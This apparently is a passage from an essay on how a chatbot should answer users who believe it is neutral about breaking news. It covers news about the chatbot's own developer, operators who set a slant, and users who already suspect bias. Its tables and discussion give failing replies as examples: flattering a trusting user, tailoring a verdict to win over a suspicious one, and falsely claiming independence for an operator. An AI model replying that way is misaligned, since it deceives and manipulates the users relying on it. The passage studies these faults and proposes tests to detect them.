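The best default is probably to correct users when they rely on the chatbot's answer because they believe it is neutral. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have tested corrections that a chatbot gives in its own answers about breaking news. This default avoids the main known drawback of general warnings, and it still corrects users who say they will believe the verdict because the chatbot is neutral.

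The choice matters less than the quality of the answer. For the user at 09:40, the answers under the second and third positions would differ by about one sentence.

| Reply | Why it works or fails |
|---|---|
| "You're right, I have no side. It looks like it was a drone." | Uses the user's trust to support a verdict that the evidence doesn't |
| "As an AI, I may have biases from my training data, so I can't be truly neutral." | True but vague, and says nothing about the port |
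| "The cause isn't established. One witness saw a drone, inspectors recorded a fuel leak last month, and investigators are still at the site." | Gives a sound answer but leaves the belief alone |
| "Being impartial can't settle this yet, because the evidence isn't in. One witness saw a drone, and inspectors recorded a fuel leak last month. I'm relying on news reports, and most of the drone reports repeat one anonymous post." | Corrects the user's reasoning in one sentence and names a specific weakness |

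If the user then asks, "So are you neutral or not?", the model has to answer under all three positions. It could say, "I have nothing to gain either way, and I'm meant to hold both sides to the same standard. But I depend on the pages my search finds, and those may not be balanced." "I'm meant to hold" is more accurate than "I hold", because a model can't confirm from within one conversation that it treats other users the same way.

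A developer could settle much of this dispute by extending the randomised test suggested earlier for flags and excerpts. Volunteers would see no disclosure, a general one or a specific one about sources. The developer would also check whether any effect lasts into a later conversation without the disclosure.

### Cases where the default isn't enough

#### News about the model's own developer

Suppose a newspaper reports that the company behind the chatbot hid a data leak, and the company denies it. A user asks the chatbot who is right, believing it "has no side". That belief is wrong in its most basic sense, because the company trained the model, wrote its instructions and would lose money if the report were true.

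University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* says the constitution avoids addressing potential conflicts between Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to an environment that people can trust. It also raises the question of how that loyalty will affect Claude's answers to researchers who examine Anthropic critically and to users who compare Claude with its competitors.

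Bias can arise without the developer intending it. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the text that Claude receives at the start of each conversation on Anthropic's own apps. Its description of Anthropic's products calls Fable 5.1 "the most intelligent generally available model". The phrase could refer to Anthropic's models or to everyone's, but either way, when a user asks Claude to compare itself with a rival, its prompt already contains Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic publishes the text, so outsiders can see the influence and test for it.

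In this case the model should disclose the conflict every time, whether or not the user mentions neutrality. The disclosure is short, specific and certain to be true, and it applies to few conversations, so users are less likely to tune it out. The model could say:

> "The company in this story made me, so I have a conflict of interest. The newspaper cites two unnamed employees and an internal email. The company denies hiding anything. I found no statement from the regulator, so I can't tell you who is right yet."

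The reply works because it includes both the evidence and the disclosure, and attributes the denial to the company. A reply such as "I'm only an AI, so I have no reason to protect my maker" would fail because training can shape a model's answers without giving it a reason it could report.

The model might also overcompensate by being harsher on its own developer to look independent. A tester can detect either fault by giving the model the same report with the developer's name replaced by a rival's. The verdict and the amount of evidence required should stay the same.

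#### An operator that has set a slant

An operator is a business that builds an app on another company's model. The opposition newspaper, for example, could run a chatbot on its website and instruct it to reflect the paper's editorial views. OpenAI, which calls operators developers, gives them broad latitude, reasoning that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude set it up to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

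The competition argument depends on users noticing the slant, but according to OpenAI's own document, users may not be aware of an operator's instructions. Someone who believes the newspaper's chatbot is neutral won't look for another one. The belief therefore does the most harm when the chatbot is most slanted, and the user's reliance on the chatbot depends on that belief almost by definition.

An operator can reasonably choose the topics, the tone and which opinions the chatbot defends. It shouldn't be able to make the chatbot claim neutrality or report a false finding. If the user writes, "You have no side, so who is right?", the chatbot could say:

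> "This assistant belongs to an opposition newspaper and reflects its views. The cause of the explosion hasn't been established. Our reporter interviewed a crane operator who saw a drone, but inspectors recorded a fuel leak at the port last month."

The reply keeps the paper's voice but includes the fact missing from the paper's own article. If the operator has asked the model to keep its instructions confidential, the model can withhold their wording and still say that it isn't a neutral source on this subject. If it said "I'm an independent AI assistant," it would be lying on the operator's behalf.

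Operators could remove much of the problem by putting a label on the chatbot's page, where users would see it before asking anything. This would also fit the US order's idea that partisan judgements should be readily visible to the user. A label can't fully replace a correction in the answer itself, because the label is lost when someone copies the answer elsewhere.

#### A user who already thinks the model is biased

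Another user writes, "I know you're programmed to defend the government, but was it a drone?" This user doesn't believe the model is neutral, so there is no such belief to correct, and telling them about possible bias would only add to a suspicion that may already be too strong. Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study argued more after a strong warning, so a debate about the model's politics is likely to take up the conversation.

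"I'm completely neutral and have no political views" would fail, because it is exaggerated and the user has no way to check it. "You're right, I probably am biased towards the government" would also fail. It admits to a specific slant without evidence, and it may lead the user to reject an answer that is correct. A better reply relies on things the user can verify:

> "You don't have to take my word for it. The crane operator's interview is on the local radio station's site, and the inspectors' report on last month's leak is public. Nobody has found drone wreckage or released footage, so the cause hasn't been established."

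The model should link the same two sources it would give any other user, and its verdict should match the one the trusting user got at 09:40. If the verdict leans further towards a drone for the suspicious user, the model is tailoring it to win that user over. A tester can catch this by comparing the two answers.

The suspicion may also be correct. If the user points to an example, such as an earlier answer that quoted only government sources, the model should check it and say so if the complaint holds. It can then search for what was missing and change the answer if the evidence supports a different one.
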